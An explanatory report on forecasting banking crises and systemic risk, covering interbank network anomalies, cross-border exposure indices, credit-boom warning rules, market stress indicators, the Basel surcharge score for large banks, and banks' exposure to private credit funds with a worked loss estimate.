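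A null model that keeps each bank's number of links is a better benchmark because banks differ so much in size. Two banks that each have many partners will often lend to each other by chance, but this looks unusual under a null model that treats all banks alike.

Squartini and colleagues also found an earlier anomaly, from the third quarter of 2000 to the end of 2004, when unusually many groups of three banks lent in a circle, with no loans in the opposite direction. If A lends to B, B to C and C to A, A may not realise that B's health depends partly on A's. The researchers think banks may have underestimated their risks as a result. From 2005, these circles became unusually rare.

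The gradual change does not show up in a network reconstructed from each bank's number of links, because that network is the null model itself. Squartini and colleagues expect the same problem with methods that use each bank's total lending and borrowing. A supervisor would therefore need data on the actual links.

The study is good evidence that the Dutch network was changing three years before the crisis, but weak evidence that such changes predict crises. A supervisor could have calculated each quarter's z-scores in 2005, since the null model uses only that quarter's data, but nobody then had a reason to read them as a warning. The data cover one crisis in one country, and the study sets no threshold for an alarm. It treats both an excess of lending circles before 2005 and a shortage of them afterwards as warnings, which means many other changes could also have counted.

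The researchers aren't certain why the patterns changed. They suggest that in calm times banks found almost any other bank acceptable as a partner and had less reason to keep returning to the same ones. If so, the change reflects general confidence, which doesn't always end in a crisis.

Squartini and Garlaschelli (2014) applied the method to world trade at ten-year intervals from 1950 to 2000 in *Stationarity, non-stationarity and early warning signals in economic networks*. The differences between the real and random trade networks were stable, so the method doesn't find instability in every network. Testing whether it can warn of a crisis would require data from other interbank markets, including some that had no crisis.

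### Lending between countries

Studies that compare countries cover more crises than a study of one banking system. *Does financial connectedness predict crises?* (Minoiu, Kang and colleagues, 2015) used the global network of financial links from 1978 to 2010. It found that a country was more likely to have a banking crisis if its own connectedness had increased and its neighbours' had decreased, even after controlling for economic conditions. The measures were most promising for the crises of 2007–2010, so earlier decades provide weaker support.

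Studies differ on whether links between countries help predict crises. *Cross-Border Lending and the International Transmission of Banking Crises* (Dieckelmann, 2020) reports that Rose and Spiegel (2010) found little evidence that trade or financial links predicted which countries the global financial crisis would hit. Aldasoro and colleagues (2018) found that banks' total foreign claims, relative to the size of the economy, improved a standard model, especially shortly before a crisis.

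Peltonen and colleagues studied 14 European countries from 2000 to early 2012. They divided each economy into seven sectors, such as banks, households and government, which gave a network of 98 nodes. They used actual data for the links between the countries' banking sectors but estimated most of the links within each country with maximum entropy. They then measured how central each banking sector was and added this to a model with 14 standard indicators, including credit, house prices and share prices.

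To imitate a real forecast, they re-estimated the model every quarter from mid-2005 and used it to predict whether a crisis would begin within 24 months.

| | Without network measures | With network measures |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Usefulness if a missed crisis costs four times as much as a false alarm | 50% | 51% |
| Pre-crisis quarters caught, out of 96 | 76 | 71 |
| False alarms, in about 365 quiet quarters | 102 | 80 |
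| Usefulness if a missed crisis costs nine times as much | 32% | 63% |
| Pre-crisis quarters caught, out of 96 | 86 | 93 |
| False alarms, in about 365 quiet quarters | 159 | 110 |

The main results weight a missed crisis four times as heavily as a false alarm. With that weighting, the network measures reduced false alarms but also missed five more pre-crisis quarters, so the overall gain was tiny. When a missed crisis was weighted nine times as heavily, they made a large difference. The improvement in AUC does not show that the benefit depends on this weighting.

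All the crises in the sample began between the third quarter of 2007 and the end of 2008, so the 96 pre-crisis quarters all come before a single wave of crises. Almost anything that was unusually high across Europe in 2006 would have appeared to predict that wave.

The test was also easier than a real forecast. When the researchers estimated the model for 2005 or 2006, they labeled the quarters that came before a crisis, using information that nobody could have had until the crisis began. Without those labels, the model would have had no crises to learn from, because the sample contains none before 2007. Peltonen and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that the comparison between the two models is still fair because both had the same advantage.

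The length of the warning period matters too. With a period of 12 months, 48 of the 658 quarters in their full sample count as pre-crisis. With 24 months, 96 do, and with 36 months, 144 do. If a signal catches 80 percent of these quarters and gives false alarms in 20 percent of the others, its alarms would be right 24, 41 and 53 percent of the time, respectively. A longer period makes the alarms look more reliable but less precise about when the crisis will come.

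Dieckelmann started from a puzzle about 2008. Germany and Switzerland had banking crises without a credit boom at home, while Australia and Canada had booms but no crisis. His explanation is that banks can import a crisis by lending to countries that are heading for one. He tested this on 33 countries, with data from the 1970s to 2019:

1. Estimate each country's probability of a crisis in the next 3 to 12 quarters from credit growth, the level of debt, house prices, share prices and the current account.
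2. For each lending country, multiply every foreign country's probability by the amount that the lending country's banks have lent there, as a share of the lending country's GDP. Average the results.
3. Add this exposure index to the model in step 1.

In early 2007, the model estimated a 37 percent probability of a crisis in the United Kingdom. Swiss banks had claims on the United Kingdom worth 42.6 percent of Swiss GDP, which added 0.426 × 0.37, or about 0.16, to Switzerland's index before averaging. Israel's claims on the United Kingdom were 8.5 percent of Israeli GDP and added about 0.03. Switzerland had a banking crisis in 2008 and Israel did not.

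Adding the index raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.84 for all countries together. On its own, the index reached 0.63, and for emerging economies it was worse than chance, at 0.36. Dieckelmann concludes that crises reach emerging economies through their borrowing from abroad rather than their lending.

He also made forecasts for each quarter from the end of 2004, using only earlier data. With separate models for small and large countries, adding the index raised the share of pre-crisis quarters caught from 73 to 80 percent and cut false alarms from 34 to 16 percent of quiet quarters. With one model for all countries, adding it lowered the share caught from 69 to 27 percent. To benefit from the index, a supervisor in 2007 would have needed to know that separate models worked better.

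Dieckelmann's way of setting the threshold can also make a model look more practical than it is. He weighs the share of pre-crisis periods missed against the share of quiet periods with a false alarm. In the example of 1,000 country-years, giving the two shares equal weight would make one missed crisis count as much as 24 false alarms. When he gave more weight to missed crises, the model for all countries caught 93 percent of pre-crisis periods but gave false alarms in 56 percent of quiet ones.

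### Credit and asset prices

Peltonen and colleagues, like Dieckelmann, used benchmark models that rely mostly on credit, asset prices and banks' balance sheets, and the network measures raised the AUC of these models by only about 0.06. Credit data also go back much further than data on any lending network. Schularick and Taylor assembled data for 14 countries from 1870 to 2008 in *Credit Booms Gone Bust*. Dieckelmann considers their work convincing evidence that banking crises often follow credit booms.

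Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, turned this idea into a simple rule and tested it on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. A country is in the "red zone" if its growth in business credit over the past three years is in the top 20 percent of the sample and its growth in share prices is in the top third. A similar rule for households uses household credit and house prices. The probability of a crisis within three years was about 40 percent after such a boom, compared with about 7 percent in normal times.

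If the risk were constant from year to year, the annual chance of a crisis would be about 16 percent in the red zone and 2.4 percent in normal times. A red-zone warning is worthwhile even if a missed crisis is only a little over one and a half times as harmful as a false alarm. But about 60 percent of such warnings would not be followed by a crisis within three years, and the rule doesn't predict the year in which a crisis would begin.

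*Failing Banks* (2025) uses American banks' accounts going back to 1863. Its model combines how close each bank is to insolvency, how much it relies on less stable funding, how fast it has grown, and the state of the economy. The researchers used only earlier data to predict the share of banks that would fail each year, and they were able to anticipate waves of failures during crises. The accounts were about as useful for identifying failing banks in crises as in other years. This doesn't rule out contagion, but it suggests that much of the warning was visible in the banks' own accounts, without data on their debts to one another.

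Combining predictors may improve forecasts further. In *Answering the Queen*, Fouliard, Howell and colleagues combine many crisis models and adjust the combination as new data arrive, which lets them forecast crises three years ahead on data not used to fit the models. *Learning from trees* (2019), published by the European Stability Mechanism, finds that high credit and low perceived risk in markets are among the best predictors of banking-sector trouble.

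### Market indicators rise when the crisis arrives

That finding is a problem for indicators that rate calm markets as safe. Danielsson (2017) makes this argument in *The ECB Systemic Risk Indicator* about the ECB's Composite Indicator of Systemic Stress (CISS), which combines market data into a number between 0 and 1.

| Date | Indicator |
|---|---|
| June 2007, when Danielsson dates the start of the crisis | 0.08 |
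| September 2008, after Lehman's failure | 0.71 |
| December 2008 | 0.84 |
| August 2017 | 0.05 |

The measures were lowest in the five years before the crisis, when banks were making the decisions that led to it, and highest after the worst was over. Danielsson compares the risk of a crisis to the risk that a dam will burst, which is greatest before it bursts, not afterwards.

Links estimated from prices behave in a similar way. *General Equilibrium Amplification and Crisis Vulnerability* (2025) calculates the average correlation between global banks for each month from 2006 to 2023. The average rose and fell with the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to move, and was about 25 percent higher in crises. The paper presents this as confirmation that contagion intensifies under stress, but banks' exposure to the same risks could also explain the increase, and a measure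 that rises during a crisis doesn't forecast the crisis. Price links may be more useful for forecasting distress at individual banks. Piloiu (2015) found that links based on extreme moves in share prices improved such forecasts for particular European banks.

Danielsson acknowledges that the CISS is meant to measure current stress, not to predict it. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, recommends using it to decide when banks may draw on their countercyclical buffer, extra capital built up in good times. An indicator that jumps when stress begins suits that decision. Danielsson still objects that newspaper front pages give the same information at the same time, and that relying on the indicator could let capital fall when it should be rising.

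His objection is strongest if supervisors treat a low reading as a reason to let banks hold less capital, and weaker if they use the indicator only to release capital that banks built up in response to a slower signal, such as credit growth. He also points out that the ECB publishes no margin of error for the indicator. It rose from 0.18 to 0.32 around Britain's vote to leave the European Union in June 2016. If its standard deviation were 0.1, that rise would not be statistically significant, although the rise between June 2007 and September 2008 clearly would be.

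Measures that miss the start of a crisis can still help to forecast the economic damage. Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt (2016), in *Systemic risk and the macroeconomy*, examined 19 measures of systemic risk in the United States and Europe over several decades. They tested whether a rise in a measure made very bad outcomes for industrial production and other economic variables more likely, rather than whether it lowered the average outcome. An early draft, Giglio, Kelly and colleagues (2013), reported that individual measures had little predictive power, but that indexes combining them predicted later economic shocks in data not used to build the indexes.

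The same research also found that the volatility of non-financial companies' shares does not help predict extreme events, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. The source of the stress therefore matters, and turbulent markets alone are not enough to signal a severe downturn.

### Why the tests can mislead

Even long records contain few independent crises. In *Financial Crises, Credit Booms, and External Imbalances*, Jorda, Schularick and Taylor identify only five episodes of global financial instability in 14 countries over 140 years. Crises in the same episode share many causes, so testing a measure on 14 countries in one episode provides much less evidence than testing it on 14 independent crises.

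Researchers also disagree about which events were crises and when they began. Peltonen and colleagues list no crisis in Spain, while Dieckelmann dates one from the third quarter of 2008. A warning for Spain in 2007 would therefore be a false alarm in the first study and correct in the second. The start dates for the Greek crisis in the two studies are more than three years apart, in early 2008 and in the third quarter of 2011.

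Thresholds can depend on information that nobody had at the time. According to Advisor Perspectives' *financial crises are predictable* (2022), the red zone uses cut-offs from the full sample, which runs to 2016. A supervisor in 1985 could not have known where the top fifth of credit growth began, because that depended partly on the next three decades of data. Both Peltonen and colleagues and Dieckelmann avoided this problem in their simulated forecasts by re-estimating the threshold each quarter.

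Statisticians also revise economic data after publication. Suppose a country has debts of 150 and the first estimate of its GDP is 100, a ratio of 150 percent. If statisticians later lower the GDP estimate to 96, the ratio rises to 156 percent. A model that gives an alarm above 155 percent would then give one when researchers test it on the revised data, although it would have given none at the time. Peltonen and colleagues allowed for delays in publication but not for revisions, because they lacked the data.

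Governments can also prevent the crisis that a signal predicts, which makes the signal look less accurate than it was. Suppose that in the example of 1,000 country-years, the authorities respond to every alarm and prevent half of the 32 crises that would have followed. The record then contains 16 correct alarms and 208 false ones, so the share of alarms that were right falls from 14 to 7 percent. The share of recorded crises that the signal caught falls from 80 to 67 percent, because the eight crises it missed still happen.

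## Reporting a forecast and acting on it

Supervisors use estimates of systemic risk to decide how much capital a bank must hold, which scenarios to test and which markets to watch, and their best-known tool does not use simulation.

### The Basel score for globally important banks

Each year the Basel Committee scores the world's largest banks by the damage their failure could do, without estimating how likely the failure is. The score is:

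score = 10,000 × Σₖ wₖ × (bank's amount of k / total amount of k for all banks in the sample)

Here k is one of five categories, each with a weight w of 20 percent. The table scores an invented bank.

| Category | What it counts | Bank's share | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 4% | 80 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to financial institutions, borrowing from them, and securities issued, a third each | 3% | 60 |
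| Substitutability | Payments, custody and other services that customers would struggle to replace | 5% | 100 |
| Complexity | Derivatives traded privately, and assets that are hard to value | 4% | 80 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts abroad | 2% | 40 |
| Total | | | 360 |

A bank with a score of 130 to 229 must hold extra equity worth 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, which count each asset in proportion to its riskiness. The surcharge rises by half a percentage point for each further 100 points of score, up to 2.5 percent, and then jumps to 3.5 percent. With a score of 360, the invented bank must hold an extra 2 percent, or 20 billion euros if its risk-weighted assets are 1,000 billion. In the Financial Stability Board's 2024 list, JPMorgan Chase had the highest surcharge, at 2.5 percent.

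The interconnectedness category is based on each bank's totals, not on how they are divided among partners, so a bank that has lent 100 to a single partner gets the same points as one that has lent 2 to each of 50 partners. Because the score uses each bank's share of the total for all banks, it also stays the same if every bank doubles its lending to the others, even though losses could then spread further.

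### Stress tests with contagion, and tests of the whole system

In a standard stress test, each bank calculates its own losses in a recession. If the centre of the five-bank network lost 80, it would fail such a test and the four small banks would pass, although the centre's default would wipe out their equity. A test can include contagion by feeding the first losses into a clearing or DebtRank calculation, then adding forced sales. In March 2026, Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook drew a similar distinction between tests of first-round losses at individual banks and wider analysis of how markets would react, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Touts Benefits of Scenario Analysis to Strengthen Financial Stability*.

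Banks are only part of the system, so the Bank of England also runs exercises that include funds and insurers. The first looked at sterling bond markets. The second, on private markets, has 46 participants, among them Barclays, Blackstone and the pension insurer Rothesay. Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) describes a five-year global recession in which British output falls by 4 percent, the central bank's interest rate reaches 7 percent and British shares lose 35 percent. The exercise works as follows:

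1. Each firm estimates its losses and states what it would do, such as sell assets or stop lending.
2. The Bank adds up the answers and tells the firms what the others plan.
3. The firms may change their plans, and the Bank analyses the result.

The second round matters because plans that would work for one firm can fail when many firms act on them at once. If ten funds each intend to sell loans worth 5, and buyers have money for only 20, most of the planned sales cannot happen. The firms state how they would react, which modellers of funding runs have to assume. But firms may act differently in a real crisis than they say they would. The Bank stresses that the scenario is not a forecast, and it plans to publish its final report in early 2027.

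### Bank lending to private credit funds

Private credit is lending by investment funds and other non-banks, usually to mid-sized firms that can't easily borrow in bond markets. Many of these lenders, including business development companies (BDCs), borrow from banks. BDCs are American investment companies that must publish a list of their loans. *The Price of Bank Funding Behind Private Credit* (Haque and Wang, 2026) describes how BDCs rely on revolving credit lines, which they can draw on when they need cash.

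The first step is to find the links in the network. *Measuring Counterparty Exposures to Private Credit* (Berg and Lee, 2026) compares earlier estimates of lending to private credit funds, which ranged from under $100 billion to over $500 billion. The studies defined private credit differently, and only some counted undrawn credit lines, foreign banks or business development companies (BDCs). Berg and Lee, at the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, combined two confidential regulatory datasets with BDCs' public filings.

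| Link | Known | Not known |
|---|---|---|
| Largest American banks to private credit funds and BDCs | $123 billion promised, $74 billion of it drawn, at the end of 2024 | Many loans that BDCs take out through separate companies |
| All lenders to American funds and BDCs | $410–540 billion | The individual lenders, except for 109 of more than 2,000 funds |
| Euro area banks to private credit | €62.5 billion drawn, from a sample of 12 banks in 2024 | Undrawn credit lines |
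| Investors to funds | About $300 billion promised but not yet paid in | What pension funds and others would sell to keep the promise |
| Funds to firms | BDCs' published lists | Most other funds' loans |

The euro area figure comes from an ECB study, *Stress in global private credit markets* (Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues, 2026). *European banks disclose €120bn of private credit exposure* (Walker, 2026) reports almost twice as much, but that total includes British banks such as Barclays, and gaps in the banks' reports make them hard to compare.

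*Early Warning Signals in Private Credit?* (Fillat, Shen and Wang, 2026), a Boston Fed study, put banks' commitments to BDCs at more than $50 billion in 2025, less than 2 percent of large banks' Tier 1 capital, which is mainly equity. It also found signs of strain among the borrowers. The share of BDC loans on which firms pay some interest by adding it to the debt rose from about 6 percent in early 2022 to 10 percent in early 2026. Yet BDCs, using their own models, still value their loans close to face value on average.

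### What the gaps leave open

To estimate losses, an analyst can borrow the ECB study's severe scenario. In it, 10 percent of private credit loans default and lenders lose half of each, while 30 percent of loans to software firms default and lenders lose 80 percent. Software gets the harsher treatment because AI may undermine some of these firms' business. If a fifth of the loans are to software firms, as in the typical BDC, the funds lose:

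0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 8.8 percent

The funds' investors absorb these losses before the banks do. A BDC may borrow at most twice its equity, so its loans would have to lose a third of their value before its lenders lost anything. Even the 104 most leveraged private funds in Berg and Lee's data had equity of $19 billion against assets of $100 billion, enough to absorb a loss of 8.8 percent.

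The table shows how much the result depends on that protection and on the size of the lending. The largest American banks have about $1,600 billion of Tier 1 capital.

| Assumption | Lending | Banks' loss | Share of Tier 1 capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe scenario, funds' investors absorb losses first | $123 billion | About 0 | About 0% |
| Ordinary year, using banks' own risk estimates | $74 billion | $0.3 billion | 0.02% |
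| Severe scenario, no protection from investors | $123 billion | $10.8 billion | 0.7% |
| The same, if these banks had made all the loans in the highest estimate | $540 billion | $47.5 billion | 3% |

The first row is too low because it implies a smaller loss than in an ordinary year. It treats every fund as average, but banks lose money on the few funds that do much worse. Protection also fails if a fund's loans were never worth what it reported, which is a real concern after the 2025 bankruptcies of First Brands and Tricolor, two borrowers linked to alleged fraud. The last row is deliberately too high because it includes loans made by foreign banks and bondholders.

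Totals can hide how concentrated the loans are among banks. If banks with a tenth of the capital had made half of the $123 billion in loans, the loss in the third row would equal 3.4 percent of their capital, not 0.7 percent. MLex's *Bank-nonbank links could amplify market stress, say ECB, ESRB* (2026) reports that a few large euro area banks account for most of the vulnerability from ties to non-banks.

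Trouble can also spread through channels other than loan losses. The ECB study added a fall of 30 percent in share prices and 25 percent in the value of high-yield bonds, which are bonds from riskier companies. Euro area banks' total losses still came to no more than 1.3 percent of their equity. Insurers and pension funds lost more, and most of the damage came from these market falls. But the researchers assumed the size of the falls instead of deriving it from the links, so the study can't show whether trouble in private credit would cause them. The $49 billion in undrawn American credit lines is another gap, because funds would probably draw on them just when banks wanted to keep their cash.

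Little of this can be tested against past events because, as the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes* points out, private markets have not faced a wider economic stress at their current size. Fillat and colleagues did test BDCs' reported loan values against later share prices. A BDC whose values were one standard deviation lower had returns about 0.5 percentage points lower in the next quarter. The reported values are therefore somewhat informative, but the test doesn't cover defaults or losses at banks.

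### Worried and calmer officials

The more worried officials emphasise how trouble could spread. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that the rapid and opaque financing of AI is making the financial system more interconnected and that stress in one area is increasingly likely to reach others. It still lists private credit among the vulnerabilities. The European Banking Authority's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026) reports that the three European supervisory authorities named private credit a key vulnerability in their autumn update.

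Officials who are less worried emphasise the size of direct losses. Fillat and colleagues conclude that a severe shock to BDCs would not threaten banks' solvency. *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit* (Volkova, 2026) reports that Cook saw no additional risk to the system in October, though she wanted more information. The ECB wrote in November that banks could suffer from their strong links with non-banks but are well placed to absorb shocks.

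These views are compatible. Direct losses look small on the known links, and the better evidence supports the calmer view of them. The worry is about the further losses that falling markets and withdrawn funding would add, and nobody has good evidence on those. None of these officials gives a probability. Readers can't check "increasingly likely" against events because it gives only a direction.

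### Writing the result

A usable report on the American banks could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Losses on loans to private credit funds and BDCs exceed 5 percent of the largest American banks' combined Tier 1 capital |
| Condition | A severe recession with the default rates above; the forecast does not estimate its probability |
| Horizon | Two years from the start of the recession |
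| Range | Losses of 0 to 0.7 percent on the loans that regulators can identify, and up to 3 percent on the highest estimate of all lending, so the event is unlikely |
| Assumptions that matter most | The amount banks have lent, whether funds' investors really absorb losses first, and defaults among software firms |
| Left out | Falls in other markets, a rush to draw on credit lines, and concentration in a few banks |
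| What would change it | Evidence of larger lending through BDCs' separate companies, lenders losing money on a fund that had reported healthy values, or the Bank of England's final report |

The analyst chose the 5 percent threshold, and a supervisor worried about a single bank would choose a different event. The forecast is about vulnerability in a crisis, so the 3 percent is not the chance that a crisis will happen. "Unlikely" applies only to the channels the forecast includes.

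### How acting on a forecast changes it

A capital increase can make a correct forecast obsolete. Suppose a supervisor sees the forecast for the five-bank network and makes each small bank replace 1 unit of its deposits with equity. It would then take a loss of 94 at the centre, rather than 80, to wipe out the small banks' equity. But banks can also meet a capital rule by selling loans or lending less, which may lower prices for others and leave firms short of credit.

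Banks also rearrange their links to suit the rules. The invented bank above could cut its surcharge from 2 to 1.5 percent, and its required capital by 5 billion euros, by lowering its score from 360 to 329. If the score uses only year-end figures, the bank can shrink in December and grow again in January. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year to prevent this.

Lending can also move outside the network that a forecast covers. After 2008, rules discouraged banks from lending to heavily indebted firms, and banks began funding private credit funds that made those loans instead, according to the trade publication Monitor Daily. A map of loans between banks would show less risk after such a change, although banks could still lose money if the same firms defaulted.

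Precautions can cause the trouble they are meant to limit. Fillat and colleagues report that in April 2026 American banks were tightening their terms for lending to private credit lenders, even as demand for loans from business development companies (BDCs) grew. Tighter terms reduce banks' future losses, but a fund that can't renew its credit line may have to cut off its borrowers. Publishing a forecast that names a weak bank could also start a run. When the Federal Reserve announced in May 2009 that ten of 19 large banks needed $75 billion more capital, the US Treasury had already promised to supply whatever those banks couldn't raise.

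A forecast that assumes a government rescue can make the rescue seem unnecessary. Suppose a cascade has a 10 percent probability if nobody intervenes, and the government would stop it in four cases out of five. The probability with the rescue is then 2 percent. If a minister sees only the 2 percent and decides that no rescue plan is needed, the probability goes back up to 10 percent. Expected rescues also support share prices, which lowers SRISK.

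A reassuring forecast can lead to decisions that make it out of date. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged British banks resilient in November 2026. Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reports that the committee also planned to lower their minimum capital requirements, while keeping a 13 percent benchmark for major banks. If banks respond by holding less capital, forecasters can't assume the same resilience next time.

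Because authorities may act on a forecast, a forecaster can publish two dated figures, one that assumes no new action and one that includes the expected response. Recording what the authorities then did, and when, keeps a later backtest from counting a prevented crisis as a simple false alarm.
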